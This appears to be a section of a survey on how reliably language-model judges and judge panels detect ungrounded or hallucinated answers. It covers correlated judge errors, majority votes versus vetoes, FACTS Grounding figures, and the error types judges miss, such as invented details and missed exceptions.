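The first argument shows that the results are stable but not that they are correct, because it includes no comparison with people. The second doesn't account for how one-sided the disagreements were. Claude and Gemini disagreed on 22% of statements, almost exactly the gap between their pass rates, so in nearly every disagreement Claude passed the statement and Gemini failed it. The other pairs' disagreements were also largely one-sided, with GPT-5.4 between the other two in strictness. When three judges differ almost entirely in strictness, the majority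 verdict is usually that of the middle one. The published figures imply that GPT-5.4 alone would have given the panel's verdict on about 98% of statements. The panel therefore protected the score from an unusually strict or lenient judge, but it changed few of GPT-5.4's verdicts.

### Agreement when errors are rare

Judges tend to agree more when answers contain many plain errors. In *An Empirical Study of Recent Large Language Models*, Priyanka, Delbru and colleagues (2026) tested models that turn a knowledge graph into text. A knowledge graph stores facts as triples, such as "clinic – opened in – 2019", and the text should state those facts without adding any. Two judges, DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash and GLM-5.3-Flash, answered three questions about each text: whether it added facts, whether it got names or values wrong, and whether it got relations wrong.

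The judges found problems in 12% to 23% of the texts from two older-style models that the researchers had trained for the task, and agreement between judges on these texts, measured by kappa, was 0.62 and 0.68. On texts from four general-purpose models, they found problems in only 2% to 10%, and kappa fell to between 0.32 and 0.45. Priyanka and colleagues attribute this to the judges agreeing on real errors but raising different false alarms. Kappa would tend to fall anyway when errors are rare, so these figures alone don't prove that explanation.

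Human labels for 110 texts from each of two models are better evidence. People found 14 unfaithful texts from the trained model, T5-large. The two judges, DeepSeek and GLM, each caught 11 of them, but DeepSeek also wrongly flagged 10 other texts and GLM wrongly flagged 3. People found 9 unfaithful texts from the general-purpose model, Nemotron-3-Ultra. DeepSeek caught 1 of them and wrongly flagged 5 others, while GLM caught none and wrongly flagged 2.

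Seven of the eight flags on Nemotron's texts were false alarms, as the explanation predicts. The texts also contained nine real errors, most of which the judges missed. All nine were unsupported elaborations, meaning plausible details that the graph did not contain. Across both models, the judges caught only one of twelve such elaborations. They did much better on the ten contradictions and wrong names or values, of which DeepSeek caught all ten and GLM caught eight.

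Anchoring could have affected these labels as well. One author labeled the texts, and another, who could see the judges' explanations, made the final decision on disputed cases. Seeing the explanations would tend to pull the labels toward the judges' verdicts, so anchoring probably doesn't explain why the judges missed so many elaborations. They may have missed even more, because nobody rechecked texts that both the judges and the first author had passed.

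### When a new judge changes the result

Differences between judges matter most when they change which model looks better. *When the Knowledge Runs Out* tested this with three-part questions and reference material that usually covered only some of the parts. For instance, a student might ask whether a foreign degree qualifies, what English score is required and whether a certain grade average is enough, when the material covers only the first two. A good answer uses the material to address the first two parts and makes no claim about the third.

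Claude Haiku 4.5 and Llama 3.1 8B each gave 150 answers with no instruction to stay within the material. With Haiku as the judge, Haiku handled 54% of the parts correctly and Llama 44%. With Claude Sonnet 5.5 as the judge, the same answers scored 30% and 32%, leaving almost no difference between the models. Sonnet found unsupported claims added to otherwise correct parts more often than Haiku did, at a rate of 56% instead of 25% for Haiku's answers and 41% instead of 26% for Llama's. Haiku may have graded its own answers more leniently, or its style may have hidden additions that only the stronger judge noticed.

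The result is fragile because the test had only 30 cases, both judges came from Anthropic, and the 95% interval for Haiku's original 10-point lead ran from 1 to 19 points. When the prompt told the models to answer only from the material, Haiku led with both judges. It scored 99% to Llama's 87% with the first judge, and 90% to 81% with the second.

The author also labeled three samples of 30 parts without seeing the judge's verdicts. In the first sample, the author and the Haiku judge agreed on 28 parts, with a kappa of 0.89. After the author added a category for correct answers with an unsupported addition, agreement in the second sample fell to 18 parts and kappa to 0.45. The author reread the 12 disagreements and attributed five to labeling errors, three to the judge and four to borderline cases. With clearer rules, agreement in the third sample rose to only 20 parts, or 22 with Sonnet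 as the judge. Many of the difficult cases were answers that slightly strengthened the material, such as "the score needed is 6.5" when, according to the material, most programs require 6.5. Agreement measured under one set of grading rules may therefore not hold under another, even with the same judge.

### Grading that is too strict

The same pilot shows how a grader can agree with a person fairly often without distinguishing good answers from bad ones. RAGAS faulted all 20 test answers, including the five that the author considered clean. Raw agreement was therefore 75%, but kappa was zero, because a grader that failed every answer would have agreed with the author just as often.

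RAGAS failed the clean answers because it counts everything that the material does not state as unsupported, including advice, arithmetic on figures in the material, and "I don't have that information". For example, a response about the clinic from the first section might read, "A quarter of the patients in 2023 were children. I don't have information on the number of doctors. Call before you visit." Nothing in it is misleading, but a grader that applies this rule could reject all three sentences. A model that said it lacked the number of doctors would then score no better on that point than one that invented a number. The author considers RAGAS unsuitable where the right response is to withhold an answer, but does not consider this a flaw, because RAGAS measures how closely an answer keeps to its context.

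A grader can also be too strict because it has not read enough of the source. Goo and colleagues had their graders check whole passages, with two graders reading in overlapping sections, so that support anywhere in the text would count. They warn that truncating passages at a fixed length makes the measured rate of unsupported citations several times higher.

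## Does a panel judge better than its best member?

In most tests, a panel judges no better than its best member, or only slightly better, although it usually judges better than its average member. Language models often make the same mistakes, so each extra judge adds less information than it would if its mistakes were independent.

### The jury theorem

The main argument for panels dates from 1785, when the French mathematician Condorcet studied groups that settle yes-or-no questions by majority vote. Under his *jury theorem*, the majority is right more often than a single member if each member is right more than half the time and their errors are independent, meaning that one member's mistake makes another's neither more nor less likely. The majority's accuracy then approaches 100% as the group grows.

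If three judges are each independently right about 70% of answers, all three are right 34.3% of the time (0.7³) and exactly two are right 44.1% of the time (3 × 0.7² × 0.3), so the majority is right 78.4% of the time. With nine such judges, the majority is right 90% of the time.

If the members are right less than half the time, the theorem works in reverse, and a majority vote is less accurate than a single member. A judge can be right about most answers and still be wrong about most of the ungrounded ones. Gemini 1.5 Pro, one of the first FACTS Grounding judges, graded 87% of the validation answers correctly but passed 56% of the ungrounded ones. A majority vote of three independent judges with that false-accept rate would pass about 60% of the ungrounded answers.

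*Probabilistic Guarantees for Reducing Contextual Hallucinations in LLMs* (2026) applies the theorem to hallucination checks. It proves that a majority vote reduces the chance that a hallucination gets through, assuming that judges vote independently and have a false-accept rate below one half. Real judges often violate one or both assumptions.

### Early evidence for panels

In *Replacing Judges with Juries* (2024), Verga, Hofstätter and colleagues proposed replacing one large judge with several smaller ones from different developers. Their panel was Command R, Claude 3 Haiku and GPT-3.5, and the large judge was GPT-4. In the main test, the judges decided whether a model's answer to a factual question contained the reference answer. The table shows each judge's agreement with people, measured by Cohen's kappa, on three sets of questions.

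| Judge | Natural Questions | TriviaQA | HotpotQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 0.627 | 0.841 | 0.830 |
| Command R | 0.734 | 0.902 | 0.815 |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 0.749 | 0.894 | **0.873** |
| GPT-3.5 | 0.726 | 0.859 | 0.833 |
| Panel (majority vote) | **0.763** | **0.906** | 0.867 |

The panel beat GPT-4 on all three sets, but it barely beat its own best member on two of them, and on HotpotQA one member, Claude 3 Haiku, did better alone. GPT-4 could also have scored higher, since telling it not to overthink raised its kappa on Natural Questions from 0.627 to 0.725.

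The panel also cost between a seventh and an eighth as much as GPT-4. The gap between its scores and human scores varied less across the models being graded, with a standard deviation of 2.2 points compared with 6.1 for GPT-3.5. This consistency helps a leaderboard rank models correctly. But the panel was matching answers to a short reference, which is easier than grading for grounding.

In *How Much Do LLM-as-a-Judge Design Choices Matter?*, Vaugrante and Hagendorff (2026) had ten models rate the sentiment and toxicity of sentences, using several prompts and rating scales. They measured each judge's bias by comparing its average rating with people's. Averaging three judges built on different models reduced this bias by 37% for sentiment and 35% for toxicity. Adding the second judge brought the largest improvement, and judges beyond the third added little.

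These reductions are relative to a typical single judge, so they don't show that a panel beats the best one. The biases were also already small, at 0.07 points for sentiment and 0.16 for toxicity on a seven-point scale. When ratings are averaged, one judge's overly high scores can offset another's overly low ones, as happened on the first FACTS panel. A majority vote on a single answer corrects a judge's mistake only if enough of the other judges get that answer right.

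### Nine judges worth about two votes

Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, measured how much the judges' errors overlap in a panel of nine models from seven developers, including GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. The panel judged 1,000 items from each of three datasets. In MNLI and SNLI, the judge decides whether a premise entails a hypothesis, contradicts it or does neither, which is close to labeling a sentence as supported, contradicted or unsupported. In AlphaNLI, the judge chooses which of two events better explains how a short story got from its beginning to its end. Every item had labels from 100 people, and the most common label counted as correct.

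For each pair of judges, Kohli calculated the correlation between their errors, φ (phi). It is 0 if the errors are independent and 1 if both judges are wrong on exactly the same items. Two judges that are each wrong on 30% of items would both be wrong on 9% if their errors were independent. With a φ of 0.39, they would both be wrong on 17%.

The *effective number of votes* is how many independent judges would carry as much information as the panel. The formula comes from survey statistics. If each judge's errors have variance σ² and the average correlation between judges is φ, then the average of *k* judges has a variance of

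σ² × (1 + (*k* − 1)φ) ÷ *k*

The average of *n* independent judges has a variance of σ² ÷ *n*. Setting the two equal gives

*n* = *k* ÷ (1 + (*k* − 1)φ)

On the MNLI items the average φ was 0.391, so the nine judges were worth 9 ÷ (1 + 8 × 0.391), or 2.18 votes. Three judges with the same correlation would be worth 3 ÷ (1 + 2 × 0.391), or 1.68. As *k* grows, *n* approaches 1 ÷ φ, which is about 2.6, so a panel with this correlation would never be worth three independent judges, however large it was.

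The effective number was 2.35 on SNLI, 2.48 on AlphaNLI and 1.99 on RewardBench, which tests whether a judge can pick the better of two answers. The table gives the percentage of items each method got right. The weighted votes are explained below.

| Method | MNLI | SNLI | AlphaNLI | RewardBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Majority vote of nine judges | 72.0 | 77.7 | 88.7 | 92.7 |
| Weighted by estimated reliability | 70.7 | 77.6 | 89.5 | 92.7 |
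| Weighted by measured accuracy | 72.2 | 77.7 | 88.7 | 92.7 |
| Weighted to reduce overlap | 72.4 | 78.4 | 86.2 | 94.1 |
| Best single judge | 71.8 | 84.2 | 91.2 | 95.5 |
| Prediction for independent judges | 94.0 | 91.7 | 96.3 | 99.5 |

The majority vote beat the best judge only on MNLI, by 0.2 points, and trailed it by 2.5 to 6.5 points elsewhere. A panel of independent judges with the same individual error patterns would have done far better. Removing Gemini 2.5 Pro raised the panel's accuracy on MNLI by 1.3 points, and six of the nine possible removals helped.

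All nine judges gave the same label to 319 MNLI items, and 29 of those labels (9.1%) were wrong. If the judges had erred independently, about 0.02% of the labels would have been wrong.

Choosing models from different developers barely reduced the overlap. The average φ was about 0.44 for two models from the same developer and 0.39 for models from different ones. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) finds that sharing a developer has a larger effect, but also that accurate models share more errors. In Kohli's panel, φ was 0.60 between Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, 0.59 between GPT-4o and Claude, and 0.52 between GPT-4o and Gemini. By the formula, those three models would be worth about 1.4 votes. The first FACTS panel also used GPT-4o, along with older Claude and Gemini models.

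Having the judges reason step by step didn't help either. It raised the average φ on MNLI to 0.46 and lowered the panel's accuracy to 69.2%.

### Weighted votes

A majority vote counts a weak judge as much as a strong one, so Kohli tried three ways of weighting the votes. The first estimates each judge's reliability from how the judges agree and disagree, without human labels. This can go wrong when judges make the same mistakes, and on MNLI it did worse than a plain majority. The second uses human labels to weight judges by accuracy, which changed almost nothing. The third also uses human labels, but to give less weight to judges whose errors overlap. It gained 1.4 points on RewardBench but lost 2.5 on AlphaNLI.

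None of the three came close to the prediction for independent judges. No set of weights can produce the right answer when all the judges are wrong, as they were on 51 of the 1,000 MNLI items.

### How far these results apply

Identifying the best judge takes human labels, as Kohli acknowledges. The average judge was right on 67.5% of the MNLI items, so using the panel instead of a randomly chosen judge would have gained 4.5 points on average. The best judge also differed between datasets. It was Qwen3-32B on MNLI and Claude Sonnet 4.5 on SNLI.

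The MNLI and SNLI items were unusually contentious. *What Can We Learn from Collective Human Opinions on Natural Language Inference Data?* (Nie, Zhou and Bansal, 2020), which collected the 100 labels per item, used only MNLI and SNLI items on which just three of the five original annotators had agreed. In one, the premise describes a person gliding with a huge parachute, and the hypothesis is that the person is falling to safety. Fifty people thought the hypothesis followed, and fifty thought it was neither entailed nor contradicted. One of those labels has to count as correct, so judges that all choose the other will appear to share an error. Of the 51 MNLI items that every judge got wrong, 36 were in the third of items that divided people most.

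However, ambiguity doesn't explain most of the overlap. Nie and colleagues used all of AlphaNLI's development set, including the easy items, and the panel was worth only 2.48 votes on it. The panel was worth 2.67 votes on the 179 MNLI items where at least 80% of people agreed.

Kohli also simulated panels of ten people by drawing labels at random from the 100. These panels were worth only 4.0 to 5.8 votes, even though the draws were independent, because anyone is more likely to miss the majority label on an ambiguous item. The formula therefore counts some ambiguity as shared error. But the simulated panels were still worth about twice as many votes as the models.

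*Blind to the Pivotal Vote* (2026) objects that an average correlation can hide value concentrated in a few identifiable cases. For instance, a third judge that is useful mainly when the first two disagree might add little to the effective number of votes but still be worth consulting in those cases.

Kohli's findings are hardest to apply to long documents, because the premises in that study were typically only a sentence long. A judge reading a 20-page contract can make a mistake by missing a clause. The judges' errors will be more independent than Kohli found if they miss different clauses, but could overlap just as much if they all miss details in the same dense passage.

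### Larger panels and other tests

Li, Yu and Li (2026), in *How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?*, used 32 judges on the same three datasets and still found only 1.97 to 2.23 effective votes. The panel was worth somewhat more for estimating how the 100 people had divided, where it did as well as 2.3 to 3.8 randomly chosen people.

Choosing members carefully helped more than adding them. Li and colleagues started with the five or seven most accurate judges and tried replacing one or two of them to find better panels. On all three datasets, and on a fourth about toxic comments, they found a swap that made the judges' errors more varied and raised accuracy by 0.1 to 1.1 points. The removed judges were among the six most accurate but had largely duplicated other strong members, while their replacements ranked 15th or lower. Finding such swaps requires human labels, though, and gains this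 small could disappear on new material.

Other comparisons with the best judge had similar results. In *SLMJury* (2026), the best of ten three-judge panels was right 89.61% of the time and the best single judge 89.55%. When judges debated instead of voting, they scored 0.7 to 3.3 points lower than the strongest participant did alone. In *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026), the median verdict of three language models never beat the most accurate comparable judge and trailed it by up to 12.8 points.

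*Who Judges the Judge?* (2025) tested groundedness directly, using a system that learns which judges to consult for each answer. The system's agreement with human ratings of groundedness was 0.54, compared with 0.56 for Claude 3.7 alone, a gap within the margin of error. The system did slightly better than any individual judge on completeness.

Repeated votes from one model add even less. In *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement*, Yang, Hou and Yang (2026) sampled several verdicts from the same judge and found error correlations of 0.94 to 0.97 for Qwen3 models on a set of difficult comparisons. At a correlation of 0.95, three votes are equivalent to about 1.03 independent votes. The smallest Qwen3 model was right 46.3% of the time with one vote and 48.2% with five.

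### Shared errors with and without a source

Judges that check facts from memory may make the same errors because they lack the same knowledge. *JuryProbe* (Zhou and Lin, 2026) tested whether giving judges a trusted reference would remove these shared errors. It took true claims from the fact-checking dataset FEVER and changed a number or a name in each. Three small models (Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen 2.5 7B and Gemma 3 12B) then judged the altered claims, first without a source and then with the reference.

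Without a source, the judges' false accepts were correlated at 0.40 for changed numbers and 0.37 for changed names, close to Kohli's figure. The three judges unanimously accepted 15.9% of the claims with a wrong number, about 3 times as many as independent errors would produce, and 3.1% of those with a wrong name, about 18 times as many. These two percentages exclude claims that GPT-4o also failed to recognize as false. With the reference, the judges never unanimously accepted a false claim.

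Zhou and Lin repeated the test with 190 false scientific claims. The small judges unanimously accepted 10 of them from memory and none when they could read the abstract of a relevant paper. Larger models shared more errors from memory, unanimously accepting 21. When the larger models checked the claims they had accepted against the abstracts, a majority of them accepted only 2.

This is good evidence that a source can remove many shared errors when the claim is short and the source directly contradicts it, but it is weak evidence about long documents. The abstracts averaged 274 tokens, about a ninth the length of the average FACTS document, and each judge had only one claim to check. A FACTS judge has to search a long answer for statements that the document may not mention. The first FACTS judges passed many ungrounded answers even though they had the source document.

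Some overlap also remained when the small judges read the abstracts, with an average correlation of 0.11. The reference made the panel worse in one case. The majority accepted about 1% of self-contradictory claims without a reference and 14% with one. Zhou and Lin limit their conclusions to short, self-contained claims.

### Vetoes among lenient judges

If every judge is too lenient, a majority vote will be too. In *Beyond Consensus*, Jain, Ahmed and colleagues (2025) had 14 models check AI-written feedback on 366 incorrect programs by high-school students. Humans labeled about 7.5% of the feedback invalid, for example because it referred to code that the program didn't contain. Most judges confirmed over 96% of the valid feedback but caught less than 25% of the invalid feedback. Gemini 2.5 Pro caught the most, 53.5%, but confirmed only 83.8% of the valid feedback.

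A majority vote caught 19.2% of the invalid feedback. A minority veto, which failed an item if at least four judges rejected it, caught 30.9% and still confirmed 95.5% of the valid feedback.

If each of the 14 judges independently caught 25% of the invalid feedback, a majority vote would catch less than 5% of it and a four-vote veto about 48%. When the judges tend to catch the same items, a majority vote catches more, because those items are more likely to attract a majority of objections. A veto catches less, because the other items attract almost no objections.

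The veto also gave better estimates of how much of each model's feedback was valid. Its largest error was 2.8 percentage points, compared with 4.8 for the majority vote after the researchers repaired missing and malformed verdicts. But most of the veto's rejections were probably wrong. If 75 out of 1,000 pieces of feedback were invalid, it would correctly reject about 23 and wrongly reject about 42. The estimated share of valid feedback would still be nearly right, because the total number of rejections, 65, is close to the 75 pieces that are invalid.

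Jain and colleagues used human labels to choose the threshold of four, and a different panel would need its own labeled examples. Vetoes also have some support on other material. *LeMAJ (Legal LLM-as-a-Judge)* (2025) compared four ways of combining judges' assessments of legal answers. The best overall was to accept any single judge's report of an error and otherwise follow the majority.

### What the FACTS panels could catch

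FACTS Grounding averages its judges' scores. If the judges tend to be wrong about the same answers, the expected average doesn't change, but the overlap matters to anyone who uses such a panel to accept or reject individual answers. Jacovi and colleagues published each judge's error rates but not how often the errors overlapped, so the panel's error rates can only be estimated as a range.

GPT-4o passed 32% of the ungrounded answers, Claude 3.5 Sonnet 45% and Gemini 1.5 Pro 56%. If their errors were independent, 8% of ungrounded answers would pass all three judges (0.32 × 0.45 × 0.56). If their errors overlapped as much as possible, the other two would also pass every ungrounded answer that GPT-4o passed, and the figure would be 32%. The same two assumptions give a range for each voting rule:

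| Rule | Errors | Ungrounded answers passed | Grounded answers rejected | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o alone | – | 32% | 17% | 75% |
| Majority vote | Independent | 42% | 3% | 77% |
| Majority vote | Full overlap | 45% | 11% | 72% |
| One-vote veto | Independent | 8% | 30% | 81% |
| One-vote veto | Full overlap | 32% | 17% | 75% |

GPT-4o had the highest balanced accuracy of the three judges. If the judges' errors were independent, both the veto and the majority vote would have higher balanced accuracy than GPT-4o. If their errors overlapped fully, the veto would match GPT-4o's verdicts and the majority vote would match Claude's, which were less accurate. The actual overlap is probably somewhere in between. Under either assumption, a majority vote would pass more ungrounded answers than GPT-4o alone.

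Passing all three judges would still be useful evidence that an answer is grounded. About 15% of the answers in the validation set were ungrounded. Among answers that passed every judge, the ungrounded share would be about 2% if the judges' errors were independent and 7% if they fully overlapped.

The two current judges, Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-5, are stricter with grounded answers, so giving each a veto rejects more of them. The error rates that Cheng and colleagues published imply that requiring both judges to pass an answer would reject between 27% and 40% of grounded answers and still let through between 17% and 32% of ungrounded ones.

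## Which unsupported answers do judges let through, and why?

A panel passes an ungrounded answer when enough of its judges miss the same error. Judges usually notice when an answer contradicts a short source, but they often overlook a plausible detail that the source doesn't contain.

Suppose the clinic's document is a 20-page report. It contains the same facts as before: the clinic opened in 2019, treated 1,200 patients in 2023, including 300 children, and closes on public holidays. Later pages add that a second site opened in 2021 with six doctors, and that the walk-in desk stays open on New Year's Day. Each of these answers is ungrounded for a different reason.

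| Type of error | Answer | Problem |
|---|---|---|
| Outside knowledge | "The clinic opened in 2019, the year before the World Health Organization declared COVID-19 a pandemic." | True, but the report doesn't mention the pandemic |
| Invented detail | "The clinic treated 300 children in 2023, mostly for asthma." | The report gives no illnesses |
| Facts wrongly joined | "The clinic opened in 2019 with six doctors." | The six doctors belong to the second site |
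| Missed evidence | "The whole clinic closes on every public holiday." | A later page gives an exception |
| Small change | "In 2023 the clinic treated 1,200 patients, including 330 children." | The report gives 300 |
| Several steps | "Adults outnumbered children by four to one." | 900 to 300 is three to one |

### Additions that the judge knows to be true

A model judge may miss that a summary gives a date for the start of the pandemic that the source never mentions, because the date is in the judge's training data. *FaithBench* (Bao, Li and colleagues, 2024) labels such additions separately, as "benign" hallucinations. The dataset contains 660 summaries that ten models wrote of 66 short passages. Bao, Li and colleagues chose passages whose summaries five existing graders, including GPT-4o, had disagreed about.

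Every grader Bao and colleagues tested had a balanced accuracy only slightly above the 50% expected from guessing. GPT-4-Turbo did best with 57.7%, followed by GPT-4o with 56.3% and a recent version of Vectara's HHEM with 55.7%. These scores are a poor guide to accuracy on ordinary summaries, because the selection removed the easy cases. The labels also affected the scores, since benign additions counted as acceptable and questionable ones as hallucinations. A strict judge therefore lost points for rejecting the pandemic answer.

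*Benchmarking LLM Faithfulness in RAG with Evolving Leaderboards* repeated the test on 750 FaithBench summaries but counted only the 396 with an unwanted hallucination and the 203 that were fully supported. GPT-4o scored 65.9% with FACTS Grounding's JSON template, and OpenAI's o3-mini scored 68.8%. The table shows approximate error rates, calculated from balanced accuracy and macro-F1 except in the last row, which uses published counts.

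| Grader | Method | False-accept rate | False-reject rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | Whole summary | 63% | 5% |
| GPT-4o | Claim by claim | 54% | 15% |
| o3-mini | Whole summary | 56% | 6% |
| o3-mini | Claim by claim | 53% | 12% |
| HHEM-2.1-Open | Whole summary | 92% | 2% |
| HHEM-2.1-Open | Claim by claim | 40% | 26% |
| o3-mini with human-labeled examples | Whole summary | 19% | 13% |

Splitting summaries into claims helped HHEM most, but its result on whole summaries is artificially poor because HHEM's own verdicts helped select the passages. With splitting, the two prompted judges caught slightly more hallucinations, but their false rejects at least doubled. Those judges also used a different prompt for single claims, which may explain part of the change.

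Human-labeled examples helped much more. Before grading a summary, the judge received nine other summaries of the same article, with the hallucinations marked and explained. Some of the nine may have contained the same mistake as the summary being graded, which would make the task easier. The method requires people to label several summaries of every article, so it is better suited to benchmarks with fixed documents than to companies checking summaries of new documents.

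Even with these examples, o3-mini passed 50 (60%) of the 84 summaries whose worst fault was a benign addition. When it could choose a separate "benign" label, it used that label for only 10 of the 84 and marked 51 as fully supported. If it had recognized these additions as harmless extras, it should have used the label more often. But people find the category difficult too, and Bao and colleagues report low agreement on it. Under FACTS Grounding's rule, all 50 passes would be false accepts, except where the outside knowledge was trivial.

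### When the document contradicts common knowledge

Suppose the clinic's report wrongly dates the start of the pandemic to 2021. An answer that repeats 2021 is grounded even though it is false, while the correct year, 2020, is ungrounded. A judge that relies on its own knowledge will wrongly accept 2020 and reject 2021.

*Judging Against the Reference* (Lee, Hwang and colleagues, 2026) tested this kind of conflict with 13 judges and four sets of questions. The judges compared each answer with a short reference answer instead of a document. The researchers replaced some correct references with false ones and told the judges to grade against the reference they received. Some false references were random names or terms of the right type, and others were plausible wrong answers.

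GPT-4o's accuracy on science questions fell from 98.5% to 49.8% with random references and from 99.1% to 77.1% with plausible ones, which are more like the errors in real documents. Across the four sets, plausible references lowered GPT-4o's accuracy by 8 to 22 points. GPT-5's accuracy fell by at most 1.3 points with plausible references and at most 2.8 with random ones.

The drop probably came from what the judges had learned in training. It almost disappeared when the researchers chose a false reference that matched what the judge had learned. The drop was larger for well-known people and for facts that never change, which a model is likely to have learned more firmly.

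The judges mostly erred by rejecting answers that matched the false reference. In the clinic example, they would be more likely to fail the answer that repeats 2021 than to pass the one that gives 2020. The experiment is therefore stronger evidence of false rejects than of false accepts, and it doesn't show how judges treat a true statement that the document doesn't mention.

Stronger instructions to follow the reference reduced GPT-4o's losses by 9 to 15 points with random references, but by less than 2 points with plausible ones. Asking GPT-4o to reason step by step reduced the losses with plausible references on all four sets, but raised the loss with random references on science questions from 49 to 66 points. A reasoning version of the open-weight model Qwen3-30B lost 14 points on those questions, while the standard version lost 49.

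In a check of only 50 examples, *Task Matters* (2025) found that GPT-4o tended to rely on its own knowledge when judging. It also suggests that GPT-5.2 could be worse, but this is based on how GPT-5.2 answered questions, not on how it judged answers. The result for GPT-5 is more direct evidence and suggests that a better judge can largely solve this problem, at least when the reference is short and explicit.

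### Invented details next to supported ones

The asthma answer is hard to catch because most of it is correct and a judge can easily find an excerpt to support it. Judges also missed almost all the invented details in the texts written from knowledge graphs.

*Does Context Matter?* (Xu, Bansal and colleagues, 2025) tested whether judges could pick the more faithful of two answers. In one pair, both answers correctly name the team with the first pick in the 2015 basketball draft, but one adds an unsupported claim about another team's pick in 2018. The paper's benchmark, ContextualJudgeBench, has 2,000 pairs in eight groups, which also cover refusals, completeness and conciseness. Each judge sees every pair twice, with the order reversed the second time, and must choose correctly both times, so random guessing would score 25%.

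| Judge | More faithful answer to a question | More faithful summary | Correct refusal over an invented answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| o1 | 84.4% | 59.2% | 48.4% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 72.0% | 50.4% | 52.0% |
| GPT-4o | 68.0% | 50.8% | 52.0% |
| GPT-4o mini | 45.6% | 42.4% | 22.8% |
| MiniCheck-7B | 83.2% | 70.4% | 20.4% |

GPT-4o succeeded on only half the pairs of summaries, even though comparing two answers should be easier than judging one alone, because the difference between them shows where the error might be. The stronger reasoning model, o1, did much better than GPT-4o on answers to questions but only 8 points better on summaries.

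MiniCheck, a much smaller specialized model, beat o1 on summaries. But MiniCheck scores each answer separately, so reversing the order of the answers can't change its choice. Guessing would therefore give it about 50%, compared with 25% for a judge whose choice can change with the order. Its lead over o1 may come partly from the test's design.

In the refusal pairs, the source doesn't answer the question. The correct response says so, and the other invents an entire answer. Even the best general-purpose judges in the table consistently chose the refusal in only about half the pairs. Xu and colleagues suggest that judges prefer answers with some substance. A model that admits it can't find the number of doctors may therefore lose to one that invents a number, at least when a judge compares the two directly. FACTS Grounding instead grades each answer separately.

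Checking one claim at a time should isolate the word "asthma". *GANDR* (2026) describes a system that checks legal answers this way. Two annotators with legal training labeled 148 of its claims without seeing its verdicts. By their labels, the system had flagged 87.5% of the claims that needed attention, and 80% of its flags were justified.

The 87.5% figure is probably higher than it would be in ordinary use. The sample drew equally from the system's four verdicts, so only a quarter of the claims were ones it had passed, and any missed errors would be in that quarter. The annotators also labeled claims that the system had already split. If the splitter had dropped "mostly for asthma", neither the annotators nor the system would have checked that phrase.

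Other systems impose rules on the judge. The prompt in *Verifiable by Construction* (2026), which covers clinical claims backed by exact quotations, allows no evidence except the quotation. If two verdicts seem equally justified, the judge must choose the one that gives the claim less credit. In *Where Do Fact-Checking Errors Arise?* (2026), a program cancels a "supported" verdict unless the judge names a supporting passage with enough confidence and reports that the evidence covers the whole claim. A second model call checks claims about what someone said. If an answer read "The director reported that 300 children came in 2023", this call would look for evidence that the director had said so.

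These rules should catch a judge that gives a verdict without naming any evidence. They are less likely to catch one that misreads the evidence, because the same judge reports whether the evidence covers the claim. If it overlooks "mostly for asthma", it will probably report that the evidence covers the whole claim.

### Facts joined from separate passages

The claim that the clinic opened in 2019 with six doctors combines two statements from the report that describe different sites. If the claim is split, a judge could quote an excerpt for each half and miss the error, especially if the excerpt about the doctors doesn't name the site. Splitting can also hide an invented cause.

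In *What Do LLM Judges Actually Verify?*, Shah, Kakade and Patel (2026) studied a related task, in which judges had to work out how two documents were connected. The documents were internet technical standards, some of which replace older standards while others only update them. The judge received the titles, dates and summaries of an old and a new standard, but no sentence stating that one replaced the other. It then had to decide whether an answer citing the old standard was still valid on a given date.

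In a pilot with 24 replaced standards, GPT-5.5 caught 23 of the outdated citations, Gemini 3.1 Pro caught 22 and Claude Opus 4.5 caught 19. Results were often worse on the six items where the new standard had a different title. GPT-5.5 caught all six, Gemini five and Claude three, while the smaller open-weight model Gemma 4 26B caught one. In the main test, every update that a judge mistook for a replacement had a title nearly identical to the older standard's. The judges therefore seem to have relied partly on how similar the titles were. A judge that relies on resemblance could easily confuse two sites of the same clinic.

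Judges did better when the source stated the connection explicitly. Shah and colleagues scored each judge by its rate of correct catches minus its rate of false alarms on still-valid citations. When the new standard's text announced the replacement, this score rose from 71 to 92 points for Claude and from 96 to 100 for GPT-5.5. The stronger judge and the clearer source both reduced the error, but benchmark designers can't rewrite their documents to make every connection explicit.

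### Evidence missed in long documents

A judge can falsely accept an answer when it misses an exception or contradiction in the source, and falsely reject one when it misses the passage that supports it. For example, a judge might take "It closes on public holidays" on the first page as proof that the whole clinic closes, without using the later exception for the walk-in desk. Requiring a quotation doesn't prevent this error, because the judge can accurately quote the first sentence, which appears to support the answer.

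Xu and colleagues grouped the results of six strong judges by source length and answer length. For the longest answers, accuracy fell from 58% with the shortest sources to 21% with the longest, which had more than 1,000 tokens. For the shortest answers, it rose from 57% to 64%.

These averages are hard to interpret because they combine all eight groups of pairs. The pairs that tested conciseness in question answering had by far the longest answers and some of the lowest scores, so they may account for much of the drop among long answers.

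Looking only at faithfulness avoids that problem. The sources averaged 414 tokens for questions and 1,754 for summaries, and all five judges in the table above did worse on summaries. But human raters had scored the summaries, whereas a language model had written many of the unfaithful answers to questions, and the model's errors may have been more obvious. Neither comparison therefore isolates the effect of length. The sources were also fairly short overall, averaging 1,048 tokens, compared with 2,500 in FACTS Grounding.

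A judge is more likely to detect an exception if it has to check every passage. In *Where Do Fact-Checking Errors Arise?*, the judge records whether each passage supports or contradicts the claim, and one possible verdict is "conflicting evidence". With this method, a judge would be less likely to miss the sentence about the walk-in desk, provided the search step had retrieved it. Splitting the answer into claims wouldn't have the same effect, because the judge could stop at the first passage that supports each claim.

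### Small changes to names and numbers

A wrong number is one of the easier errors to check if the judge finds the right passage. Given a trusted reference, three small models never all accepted the same altered number or name. But newer and larger models missed 15% of the altered facts in GaRAGe's passages. The tests differ in several ways, but the results suggest that finding the right passage in a longer text is harder than comparing two numbers.

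Judges can also mistake a match in topic for support. *Is this Citation on Point?* altered real legal citations by naming a different case or by changing only the page number. Models that missed a wrong page had accepted the citation because the case dealt with the right topic, without checking that the cited page supported the statement. A judge could pass "330 children" in the same way, after seeing that the report discusses child patients in 2023. Telling the models to check the cited page caught more errors but also made them reject more good citations.

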